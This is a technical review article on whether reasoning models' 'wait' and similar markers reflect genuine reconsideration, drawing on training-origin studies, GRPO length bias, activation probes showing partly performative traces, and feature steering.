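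Over many problems, the luck should even out. A harmless habit will therefore persist, but it won't spread steadily unless it accompanies success or the training method favors longer texts, as Kambhampati and colleagues argue DeepSeek's does. If researchers could rule out a bias toward length, a large rise in markers during training would suggest that the markers accompany something useful, though not necessarily reconsideration.

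Some evidence suggests that this kind of training improves answers without improving the written reasoning. Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, applied it to the maze models and found that accuracy rose but the validity of the traces did not. Models that had learned from mismatched search records also became more accurate, though their traces remained almost entirely invalid. Pavel Izmailov, of New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that reinforcement learning probably doesn't encourage models to describe their reasoning faithfully.

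d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro take a harsher view of pivots, calling them "symptoms of unstable inference behavior". On this view, a change of strategy is a sign that the model is uncertain, without being a way of resolving the uncertainty. This differs from the idea of a harmless habit, because an unstable model may abandon good work.

### How the readings combine

All of these accounts could be partly right. A base model could learn "wait" from human writing. Reinforcement learning could then make the word more common because it sometimes led to useful checks, and also spread it to places where nothing needed checking. The finished model might write "wait" to correct a premise about a chemical compound, and again while rereading its correct answer to a sum about a robe.

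The imitation and reward readings are about where markers come from, while the reconsideration reading is about what they do. The three conflict only if someone claims that one of them covers nearly every case. Kambhampati and colleagues don't claim this, since they allow that some traces may have a meaning people can interpret. The useful question is how often markers lead the model to reconsider, and under what conditions.

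### What people can report about their own thinking

Comparisons with people usually assume that a person's "wait" matches something in their thinking. Alona Fyshe states this assumption in *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an article from the Canadian AI institute Amii. Fyshe says that when people think aloud, their words usually match their thoughts, while models' words do not. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether the claim about people is true.

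Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. One of their examples is an experiment Maier published in 1931. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Asked how, they said things like "It just dawned on me". Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the hint. Some had earlier seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of those people said it had helped them, rather than the real hint.

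In an experiment of their own, Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorize pairs of words. Memorizing a pair such as "ocean" and "moon" raised the chance that a student would later give a related answer, such as "Tide" when asked to name a detergent, from 10% to 20% on average. The students almost never mentioned the pairs as a reason, and instead said, for instance, that their mothers used Tide. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people infer a plausible cause for what they did, and are right when that cause happens to be the real one.

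Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the timing of the report matters. People who explain themselves afterwards may have to guess about things they never attended to, while people who talk as they work only have to voice what is already in short-term memory. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 might mention the intermediate result 315 but not the automatic recall of single-digit sums. Ericsson and Simon expected such talk to slow the work slightly without changing its course, and to be less complete around sudden shifts of attention, because the stages of an interruption don't enter short-term memory. So even a person thinking aloud may say "wait" without being able to report what prompted it.

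A model's trace resembles thinking aloud in its timing, but the words have a different role. Ericsson and Simon hold that a person who stopped talking would go on thinking in much the same way. In a model, as Levy and colleagues emphasize, only the text carries information from one step to the next. The trace as a whole is therefore more than a commentary, although *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that later computation may not use what the model has written. *On Anthropomorphizing Token Traces*, a researcher's commentary on the ICML paper, adds that models inherit the weakness Nisbett and Wilson described. If people often invent accounts of their reasoning afterwards, a model that imitates those accounts learns how people talk about reasoning.

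A direct comparison suggests that people's words warn of failure better than models' words do. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud and about 192,000 traces from 18 models. When people went wrong, their reasoning became incoherent and they commented more on what they did or didn't know, whereas models' wrong traces stayed highly coherent. If the same holds for markers, a "wait" from a person is better evidence of failure than a "wait" from a model.

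People can reason well and still misdescribe how they did it, so how accurate or convincing a trace is provides only weak evidence of whether a model is deliberating. It makes more sense to examine what triggers the markers and what they change.

### Three tests of deliberation

A marker is part of deliberation, in a practical sense that doesn't require the model to feel doubt, if it passes three tests:

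1. The marker responds to the model's own state. "Wait" should be more likely when the model's activations contain signs of an error or of an unsettled answer than when they don't, even if the visible text looks much the same.
2. What follows the marker can change the answer. An answer forced at the marker should sometimes differ from the one the model reaches after continuing.
3. The change tends to be an improvement. Wrong answers should become right more often than right answers become wrong.

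Passing one test isn't enough. If software inserted "Wait" at random, the next lines might still correct some errors, but the word would not be a response to anything in the model. A model could also write "wait" whenever it was uncertain and then repeat itself. Or it could change its answer exactly when it was most uncertain and make the answer worse.

The table gives the expected result if each account were true of most markers. Unstable generation has its own row because its expected result differs from that of a harmless habit.

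| Account | Responds to the model's state? | Can change the answer? | Tends to improve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real reconsideration | Yes, especially to errors | Yes | Yes, repairs outnumber spoiled answers |
| Learned style | Mainly to wording and position, such as the start of a paragraph | Rarely, or no more than other added text would | No more than other added text would |
| By-product of training | Weakly, since the habit spreads to places where nothing is wrong | Sometimes | Only where useful checks earned the reward |
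| Unstable generation | Yes, to uncertainty rather than to errors | Yes | No, and it may do harm |

The first test alone can't separate reconsideration from instability, because an uncertain model is also more likely to be wrong. The third test separates them better. For all three tests, extending results from open-weight models to closed ones is an assumption.

The learned-style and by-product-of-training readings are harder to tell apart, since both allow for many idle markers. The clearest difference is when the habit appeared. If models learned it by imitation, markers should already be present in base models or in the example traces they were trained on. If reward produced it, markers should become more common during reinforcement learning.

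## Where the habit of writing "wait" comes from

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the usual evidence that reward produced the habit, because it went straight from text prediction to reinforcement learning, with no example traces in between. DeepSeek presented the "Wait, wait. Wait" passage as a sign that the model had learned to rethink, and supported this by counting ten words that three people had chosen as suggesting reflection: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". Their count rose five- to seven-fold during training.

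"Wait" followed its own pattern. It was almost absent early in the 10,400-step training run, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. *DeepSeek-R1* interprets this as the model learning different forms of reflection at different stages.

At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both accuracy and response length jumped as a result. The spikes in "wait" came at about the same time. DeepSeek counted total occurrences without adjusting for length, so some of the increase in all ten words could be due to longer responses.

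### Reflection before reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on checked answers can only strengthen text that the model already produces at least occasionally, so it matters what the base model writes before this training. In the pilot study *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 mathematics questions to several base models and collected 40,000 responses from each. They found phrases such as "recheck", "try again" and "let's think again" in responses from Qwen, DeepSeek and Microsoft models, but none in those from Llama-3.1-8B. They left "wait" out of the search because it often appeared without any reconsideration.

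That study did not include DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero. The same team, Liu, Chen and colleagues, then tested it in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). They ran it on 500 questions with R1-Zero's prompt, and it also produced a fair number of self-reflections. In a response about Pascal's triangle, it interrupted a calculation with the stage direction "awkward silence", followed by "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." It then gave a correct formula for the number of entries in the first n rows.

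The phrase "awkward silence" reads like something from an internet forum, and the model did not learn to write it from a reward for correct mathematics. DeepSeek trained this base model on web pages and e-books. The company says it did not deliberately add machine-written text, but that some of the pages contained answers from OpenAI's models. The base model could therefore have learned to interrupt itself from people or, less directly, from other models.

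The pilot study also looked at what the reflections did. In responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it found four patterns:

- The model checks a correct answer and confirms it.
- The model corrects a wrong idea.
- The model replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. In one case it changed x = 12 to x = 4.
- The model keeps reconsidering and never produces a valid answer.

Liu and colleagues call the last two "superficial self-reflection". In a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most reflection phrases occurred in responses with wrong final answers. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model scored only 33% on a similar set of questions with the same prompt. At that score, most occurrences of almost any word would be in wrong responses.

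The pilot study proposes instead that reinforcement learning turns superficial reflection into useful reflection. The team trained a small Qwen model on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.1. For the first 88 steps, the model mainly learned the format, and its responses got shorter. It then began to make more attempts per response, and its reward and response length both rose. This fits the proposal, but the researchers inferred the proposal from the overall curves and did not test whether individual retries had become more useful.

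### The length bias in GRPO

Longer responses have more room for "wait", so anything in training that favors length can also increase the word's count. R1-Zero's training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores each attempt against the rest of its group.

In the version of GRPO that Liu and colleagues analyze, the training procedure also divides each attempt's contribution by its length. In the earlier example of 4 right attempts out of 16, this spreads the scores over the tokens as follows:

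| Attempt | Score | Per token, if 100 tokens long | Per token, if 1,000 tokens long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +1.73 | +0.0173 | +0.00173 |
| Wrong | −0.58 | −0.0058 | −0.00058 |

Each token of the long wrong attempt receives a tenth of the penalty that each token of the short one does. If the long attempt contains a "wait", training discourages the word only a tenth as strongly. Among right attempts, the division favors short ones instead, because each of their tokens gets a bigger boost.

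The team's corrected method, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), removes this division. It also removes the division by the group's standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that nearly all attempts get right or nearly all get wrong. In the same example, every token of a wrong attempt of either length would then receive −0.25 (the reward of 0 minus the average of 0.25).

Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen base model with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Under both methods, responses at first grew longer as the reward rose. With GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, but Dr. GRPO prevented this. It also made wrong answers on the test questions much shorter without lowering accuracy. The bias therefore caused some of the lengthening, but some remained after the correction.

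How much of this applies to R1-Zero is uncertain. The formula for GRPO printed in *DeepSeek-R1* contains no division by length, so the bias may not have been present in that run. R1-Zero's responses also don't have the pattern the bias would produce by itself. Liu and colleagues measured the average length of responses from R1-Zero and its base model on the same 500 questions:

| Final answer | DeepSeek-V3-Base | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
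|---|---|---|
| Right | 621 characters | 4,965 characters |
| Wrong | 1,039 characters | 8,206 characters |

Right and wrong responses both became about eight times as long, although the bias rewards short right ones. A tendency to write long wrong answers could have spread to right ones, since the model can't determine in advance whether its answer will be right. R1-Zero also solved harder questions than its base model did, and harder questions require longer answers.

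The same figures allow a rough check on DeepSeek's word counts. If responses became eight times as long and contained five to seven times as many reflective words, those words became slightly less frequent per page. The two measurements used different questions and may cover different stretches of training, so we can't conclude that the rate fell, but the ten-word count doesn't establish that it rose either. "Wait" is better evidence of an increase, because it was almost absent at first and later spiked sharply.

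Response length and reflection can also change separately. When the pilot study's team trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics problems, its responses got shorter for about 1,700 updates and then longer, but the number of reflection phrases did not follow the same pattern.

### Tracing the word through training

A better test is to count "wait" itself per 1,000 tokens, so that longer responses don't automatically raise the figure. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Inherited, Not Invented* for 120 models, including some they trained themselves. For several models, they also examined checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. They sampled answers to MATH-500, a standard set of 500 math problems, and treated a model as lacking the word if it wrote "wait" fewer than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens, or once in 20,000.

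The researchers compared models with different training histories to separate the possible sources of the habit. To test whether reward could produce it, they looked at base models that didn't write "wait" and were then trained directly with reinforcement learning. To test whether models could learn it by imitation, they looked at models that didn't write "wait" before being trained on reasoning traces. They also followed OLMo-3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, whose developers released checkpoints from every stage of training.

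| Training history | Models that write "wait" afterwards | Median uses per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from a base model without the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Imitation of traces, from a base model without the word | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Further training of a base model that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

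The 18 runs in the first row raised accuracy by a median of 42.9 percentage points, so training worked even where "wait" was absent. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, although its base model scored low partly because of the prompt. The trained model wrote "wait" 4 times in about 2.4 million tokens. Other markers didn't replace it. In the researchers' own runs starting from Qwen2.5-Math, "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" were also missing, and when a sentence opened with a word from their list, that word was almost always "however".

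The exception was General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B. Its base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, and after reinforcement learning the rate rose more than a hundredfold, to 0.29 per 1,000 tokens. Most uses were self-corrections, such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." Kou and colleagues suspect that the word was already latent in the base model, because Qwen3's developers had increased the share of reasoning material and synthetic data in its pretraining. R1-Zero could be similar, since its base model wrote "wait" at least occasionally and the word later became common, but neither DeepSeek nor Liu and colleagues give the base model's rate.

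OLMo-3 began to write "wait" often while it was still being trained to predict text. Up to the end of the main pretraining stage, it wrote the word at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. The rate rose to 4.03 during mid-training, a shorter stage of text prediction on selected material that included reasoning traces. A panel of annotators examined 27 uses from each of these two stages and judged 2 of the earlier ones and 15 of the later ones to be reflective, so some of the increase came from uses that were not reflective.

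Imitation has a similar effect later in training. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which learned from R1's traces, writes "wait" 3.25 times per 1,000 tokens, while its base model almost never does. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B also learned from traces, but it rarely writes "wait" and very often opens sentences with "but" and "perhaps".

The style of R1's reasoning traces came partly from editing. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or to avoid personal pronouns. To make the conversational examples that R1 first learned from, annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's traces, and a model then rewrote more in the same style. DeepSeek wanted a first-person voice because users found it more engaging, though it acknowledges that such a voice may lead to unwarranted trust. *DeepSeek-R1* says that R1's vivid reasoning patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". A "hmm" in R1, or in a model distilled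 from it, may come as much from this rewriting as from any reward.

### What reinforcement learning does to an existing "wait"

Reinforcement learning can raise, lower or barely change how often a model that already writes "wait" uses the word. In the released OLMo-3 run that applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, the rate rose from about 5 to about 12.7 per 1,000 tokens. In Xiaomi's MiMo-7B, it rose from 4.95 to 6.62. But when Kou and colleagues trained the same OLMo-3 base model with their own version of GRPO, the rate after 400 steps was 0.81 times the starting rate, compared with 1.58 times at the same point in the released run. The rate barely changed when OLMo-3's developers applied reinforcement learning after imitation.

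Kou and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which didn't use the word, to imitate 512 correct traces with sentences that began with "Wait,". The model then wrote it 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model wrote it zero times in more than 3 million tokens, although Kou and colleagues had predicted that this training would make the word more frequent. Over the same steps, the model's accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

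Response length might have explained the drop in "wait," because almost half of the model's responses before reinforcement learning had hit a 3,072-token limit and received no reward. The researchers repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens, and "wait" still almost vanished from completed responses. In a parallel run, they planted the neutral opener "Next," instead, and its rate fell to about 12% of what it had been. Training seems to have reduced planted openers in general, and "Wait," most of all. This is evidence against the idea that reward preserves any harmless habit, at least for this model and method.

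Where reinforcement learning made "wait" more common, it also changed how the model used the word. Early in the OLMo-3 run, the model wrote sentences such as "Wait, is that correct?" By the end, it also wrote "Wait, 2 is 2/1", which restates a value that was already right. The model solved one problem at three checkpoints in responses of similar length, and "wait" appeared 10, then 16, then 36 times. Sentences that began with "wait" shrank from an average of 11.8 words to 6.1, and the comma after it often disappeared.

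That looks like a word losing its meaning, and Kou and colleagues had predicted that its connection to mistakes would weaken. To test this, they took correct partial solutions, made a copy of each with one arithmetic error, and let the model continue both. They recorded whether a marker appeared within two sentences. For "wait" alone, the results were:

| | OLMo-3 base model | After reinforcement learning |
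|---|---|---|
| "Wait" after an error | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| "Wait" after correct working | 19.9% | 25.4% |
| d′ (ability to tell the two apart) | 0.77 | 1.29 |

The measure d′, which comes from research on perception, is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve. It would be zero if "wait" were equally likely after right and wrong steps. The word therefore became a better indicator of errors, although it also appeared more often after correct steps.

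When errors are rare, "wait" can appear mostly after correct steps even though it is more likely after an error. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 steps contain an error. At the final checkpoint's rates, "wait" would follow about 37 of those errors and about 241 of the 950 correct steps, so 13% of its appearances would follow an error. In the base model the share would be 11%. The test used simple arithmetic errors that the researchers had inserted, and a model's own mistakes may be harder for it to detect.

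Apart from the planted word and the researchers' other training runs, the evidence for where "wait" comes from is observational, and models that learned from traces also differ in other ways from models that didn't. The 18 runs without the word started only from Qwen2.5, Mistral or Qwen3 base models. All of the reinforcement learning runs used English mathematics and models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, far smaller than R1-Zero. Closed models may have acquired the word in other ways, which outsiders can't check because the developers don't release base models or training checkpoints.

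Counting a word also doesn't measure reflection, and using a model to label revisions has its own problems. Kou and colleagues used a judge model to estimate how often sentences in the OLMo-3 run revised something. By its labels, the share fell from 26.0% to 12.9% during reinforcement learning, but human annotators who labeled the same 60 sentences found a rise from 1.3% to 15.9%. The judge model had greatly overcounted revisions in the base model's text. A second judge model's labels also showed a rise.

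### Which habits help a model improve

If the word is dispensable, the underlying behavior may matter more. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown. A typical problem is to combine 25, 30, 3 and 4 using arithmetic to make 32, for example with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

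The researchers looked for four behaviors: verification (checking a result), backtracking (dropping an approach that fails), setting subgoals, and backward chaining (working from the target back to the starting numbers). Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen did all four much more often than Llama. Backtracking was also limited in the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, so greater size didn't make up the difference.

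Gandhi and colleagues tested whether these habits caused the gap by teaching Llama some of them before reinforcement learning. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that displayed chosen behaviors, then trained Llama to imitate them. When the solutions included backtracking, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen after reinforcement learning. Solutions with the right behaviors but wrong final answers worked as well as correct ones.

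Two control sets tested whether extra text alone would help. One had empty traces, and the other had traces of placeholder tokens as long as the real ones. Llama's score stayed at roughly 30% to 35% after training on either set. Qwen's own behaviors disappeared after training on empty traces, so imitation can remove a useful habit as well as supply one. The content of the trace mattered in this task, unlike in the experiments where meaningless dots could replace a trace.

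After Llama had learned from examples of all four behaviors, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened the other two. In the other experiment, the planted "Wait," disappeared. A natural explanation for both results is that training keeps habits that help find answers and drops words that don't, although the two experiments used different models and tasks.

Even the Countdown examples that ended in a wrong answer may also have taught Llama how to search for solutions in that game. Gandhi and colleagues therefore gave Llama further text-prediction training on mathematical web pages, filtered to contain more of the four behaviors. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen during reinforcement learning. This result is limited to small models and one number game, and it relies on a judge model to identify the behaviors.

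A model can check its work and change course without the word "wait". The Qwen2.5 model in the Countdown experiment did both, though Kou and colleagues found almost no uses of the word in other Qwen2.5 base models. Later in its training, the Countdown model stopped writing comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it reached the target. Someone searching for markers would have concluded that the model was reflecting less, while it was getting better at the game.

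### What the origin can and can't show

In models where researchers can trace the origin of "wait", it nearly always comes from text the model learned to imitate. Reinforcement learning then determines how common the word becomes. This weakens the claim that R1-Zero invented self-correction. An increase in "wait" during training doesn't show that a model has gained a new ability, particularly if nobody has measured how often its base model wrote the word.

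A word copied from training text can still have a function. The English phrase "going to" described movement before it became a way to talk about the future, and a listener can't learn what it means in "it's going to rain" from that history. OLMo-3 acquired "wait" from training text, and reinforcement learning then made the word a better signal of arithmetic errors. A single model can also use "wait" in more than one way. *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes uses that precede a jump in the model's confidence in its answer from later uses that mostly double-check the answer.

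The 17 successful runs without "wait" show that a model can improve without the word, perhaps by reflecting in other words or by trying alternatives without comment. They don't show that the word is useless in models that do write it, because a model that has learned to begin its checks with "wait" might still depend on the word to start them.

Kou and colleagues tried to test this by inserting "Wait," after correct steps. According to a judge model, the OLMo-3 base model then revised the step 11.7% of the time, compared with 5.0% after "Next,". After reinforcement learning, the figures were 20.8% and 5.5%. Even a Qwen base model that never wrote "wait" on its own seemed to respond strongly to it, perhaps because it had learned what usually follows the word without learning to write it. However, the judge agreed poorly with human annotators on these cases, and an automatic check for changed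 values was unreliable, so the researchers consider the test inconclusive.

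## Whether the model's internal state shifts when it writes a marker

After reinforcement learning, OLMo-3 was more likely to write "wait" after a planted arithmetic error than after correct working. But the error was visible in the text, so the model could have reacted to what it read. Researchers have to examine the model's activations to find out whether it also writes markers in response to something it hasn't written down. Most ask whether the model's likely answer was still unsettled when the marker appeared.

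### Reading the answer early

A probe can estimate which option a model will choose while the model is still working on a multiple-choice question. Researchers cut each finished trace at a random point and train the probe to predict the model's final choice from the activations up to that point. Because the target is the model's own answer, right or wrong, the probe doesn't need to solve the question.

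Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found that the type of probe matters a great deal. A simple linear probe, which uses the activations at a single token, matched DeepSeek-R1's final answer only 32% of the time, little better than guessing among four options. An attention probe, which combines the activations from all the tokens so far, reached 88%. In outline, it computes

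z = Σ aᵢhᵢ, and then P(answer) = softmax(Wz)

Here hᵢ stands for the activations at token i, and aᵢ is the weight that the probe gives to that token. W turns the weighted average of the activations into a score for each option. Training determines both W and the rule for choosing the weights. The same kind of probe scored 28% when trained on random labels, so the 88% score came from information in the activations. That information seems to be present only at certain tokens.

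Boppana and colleagues compared the probe with forced answering and with a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge read the partial trace and named the option the text leaned toward, or replied "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign. When the probe and forced answering find the final answer long before the judge does, the model has an answer available that a reader couldn't get from the trace.

They ran these comparisons on DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b with two tests. MMLU-Redux is a general-knowledge test covering 57 subjects, and many of its questions require only recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics that usually take several steps of reasoning.

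On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering could usually predict the final answer from the start of the trace, well before the judge could. In one question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe gave option B a probability of over 90% before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's output stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved at similar rates.

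They compared how fast the probe and the judge improved over the trace, where a difference of zero means both improved at the same rate. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The gap between the two benchmarks was smaller for gpt-oss-120b, at 0.435 and 0.227. However, the probes were trained only on MMLU-Redux traces. On GPQA-Diamond, the gpt-oss-120b probe matched the final answer 51% of the time, compared with 68% for the R1 probe, so its results on these harder questions are less reliable.

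The probe's confidence was a good indicator of whether the answer was settled. Stopping R1 on MMLU-Redux as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence kept 97% of the original accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens. In smaller models distilled from R1, the final answer was harder for the probe to predict at the start of the trace, probably because these models store less knowledge and have to work out more of the answer as they generate the trace.

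### Markers in confident traces

If markers were only a habit, they should be about as common in traces where the answer was never in doubt as in other traces. To test this, Boppana and colleagues had the judge model label backtracking, realizations and reconsiderations, which they called "inflection points". These are roughly pivots, but the judge's instructions listed "Wait", "Actually" and "Hmm" as typical signs, so some of the labeled points may be markers without a real change. The team counted a trace as highly confident if the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% at every step. On MMLU-Redux, 215 of R1's 522 traces qualified, as did 124 of gpt-oss-120b's 514.

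| Inflection points per step | Highly confident traces | Other traces |
|---|---|---|
| R1, reconsiderations | 0.015 | 0.033 |
| R1, realizations | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| R1, backtracking | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| R1, total | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| gpt-oss-120b, total | 0.053 | 0.096 |

R1 had about 2 inflection points per 100 steps in highly confident traces, where the probe never registered any serious doubt, and 4 or 5 in other traces. This twofold difference doesn't support the claim in Boppana and colleagues' abstract that inflection points occur "almost exclusively in responses where probes show large belief shifts". R1's overall rate was 0.038 per step, and for rates of 0.020 and 0.045 to average out to that, about 28% of all steps must have come from highly confident traces. Those steps would contain 0.28 × 0.020 / 0.038, or about 15%, of R1's inflection points. The same calculation gives about 10%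 for gpt-oss-120b.

The table also doesn't measure belief shifts. The others would include a trace in which the probe stayed at 60% throughout and one in which it rose smoothly from 85% to 99%. Question difficulty could explain part of the gap, since hard questions probably make a model both less confident and more likely to check its work. The counts are adjusted for the length of the trace but not for the question. They do support the weaker claim that R1 and gpt-oss-120b reconsider more often on questions where their answer isn't settled from the start.

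### Whether the shift and the marker coincide

A better test of the stronger claim is whether the probe's output changes near the marker, and in some cases it does. In a question about printing part of a tuple in Python 3, the probe's top answer was at first the one that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as R1 went through the options. At step 38, R1 began discussing the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's output switched to another answer.

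To see how common this is, Boppana and colleagues defined a shift as a 20% change in the probability of the leading answer from one step to the next, and looked for inflection points in the following ten steps. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift as in windows without one. This pattern did not appear on GPQA-Diamond, where the model had to reason more. For gpt-oss-120b on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations occurred in 59% of windows after a shift and 35% of other windows, but on GPQA-Diamond inflection points were less common after a shift.

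The reverse test, whether a shift follows an inflection point, showed little or no effect for R1. For gpt-oss-120b, the paper's main text describes inflection points as coming before shifts, while its appendix reports links in both directions. Changing the window size or the threshold for a shift also changed the results considerably. Boppana and colleagues conclude that the timing varies between responses, datasets and models. Their evidence linking markers to uncertain questions is much stronger than their evidence linking a particular "wait" to a particular change of mind.

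One reason for the mixed timing could be that the text lags far behind the internal change. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the smaller gpt-oss-20b navigate a grid with a key and a locked door, and made it choose a move at many points in each trace. The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled. In the 753 decisions where the model stated a choice in the trace, its preference had nearly always settled first, typically 523 tokens earlier. If a change of answer can take hundreds of tokens to appear in the text, a search of the next ten steps will miss many of the connections between the two.

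### Tone and uncertainty

A simpler approach is to use the model's token probabilities. *Oops, Wait* measured them at the start of each paragraph for the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. "Wait" had an average probability of 15% in traces that ended in a right answer and 26% in those that ended in a wrong one. This is consistent with the model writing "wait" in response to problems in its reasoning, but wrong answers are also more common on hard questions, which may call for more checking anyway.

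Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Aha Moments*, asked whether a human-sounding tone goes with uncertainty. They compared four models distilled from R1 with instruction-tuned models of the same size and family. The tasks were Countdown and Knights and Knaves, a puzzle in which some people always tell the truth, others always lie, and the solver has to work out who is who. The team chose one set of sentence openers that sound like a person thinking, such as "Hmm" and "Wait", and another set that sound like plain working, such as "Calculate" and "First". At the start of each sentence, they computed

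score = log(P(human-sounding) / P(plain))

with a tiny constant added to both parts to avoid dividing by zero. If the model gives 40% to the human-sounding openers and 20% to the plain ones, the score is log 2, or 0.69. If it gives them equal probability, the score is zero. The instruction-tuned models averaged below zero at every level of difficulty. The distilled models' average rose with difficulty and eventually passed zero, so they became more conversational as the puzzles got harder.

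Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the tone is more than style. But instruction-tuned models also became somewhat more conversational on harder puzzles. The distilled models had also learned from R1's traces, which could have taught them to sound more hesitant on hard problems. The score therefore does not show whether the tone depends on uncertainty about the answer or on the kind of problem.

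The team measured uncertainty by averaging the probabilities of the tokens in each sentence. Sentences of self-reflection usually scored low, and one "Hmm." from the smallest distilled model scored only 0.05. The distilled models' average fell as Countdown puzzles got harder, as expected if the models were less certain. But it rose as Knights and Knaves puzzles got harder, perhaps because the models used more of the trace to restate the given facts, which are easy to predict. So this measure depends heavily on wording. "Hmm" can have a low probability just because many other openers would fit, even when the model's answer is settled.

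Yang and colleagues also tested whether the models' activations grouped puzzles by difficulty. They report that the groups became clearer in the deeper layers of two instruction-tuned models and blurrier in those of their distilled counterparts, and suggest that an "aha moment" changes how the model represents a problem's difficulty. However, the groups were hardly distinguishable in either kind of model, with all reported clustering scores between −0.05 and 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, where zero means no separation.

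### Internal features just before "wait"

Probes and probabilities show only that markers and internal states are correlated. To find out what makes "wait" more or less likely, researchers have to change the activations.

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, studied an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from R1. They trained a crosscoder, a network that breaks the activations of two related models into a shared list of simpler components, called features. Theirs covered the distilled model and its base model and had 32,768 features. They cut traces just before "wait" and estimated how much each feature contributed to the word's probability:

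contribution = P("wait") − P("wait" with the feature set to zero)

If "wait" had a probability of 0.30, and removing a feature lowered it to 0.22, that feature's contribution would be +0.08. The team kept the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

Features that made "wait" more likely were mostly active in passages of backtracking, on words such as "wait" and "But". Those that made it less likely were more varied. Some were active as the model finished reasoning, such as on the last full stop, and others when it returned to an earlier step. Many of them belonged mainly to the distilled model, so training on reasoning traces seems to have taught the model when to leave "wait" out as well as when to write it.

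Every word has some features that make it more likely and some that make it less likely, so finding such features for "wait" doesn't by itself connect the word to reasoning. Troitskii and colleagues therefore steered the model with each feature, starting just before a "wait" in a problem about finding three primes that add up to 100. Strengthening the features that make "wait" more likely often produced only "WaitWait…", and the team suspects that these features do little more than promote the word. Among the features that make "wait" less likely, one made the model keep saying it should go back to its initial approach, another made it repeat "I don't know", and a third made it switch to a half-remembered question. A few features led the model to finish when steered in one direction and to write text such as "Wait a second, hold on" when steered in the other.

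These changes didn't make the model more accurate. It solved 81 of 100 mathematics problems without steering. Strengthening each of three features that lower the probability of "wait" gave scores of 79, 81 and 84, differences small enough to be chance. Strengthening a feature that raises the probability gave a score of 61. All four features lengthened the typical response, by 21% to 45%. So the features affect what kind of text comes next, but strengthening them didn't produce useful corrections.

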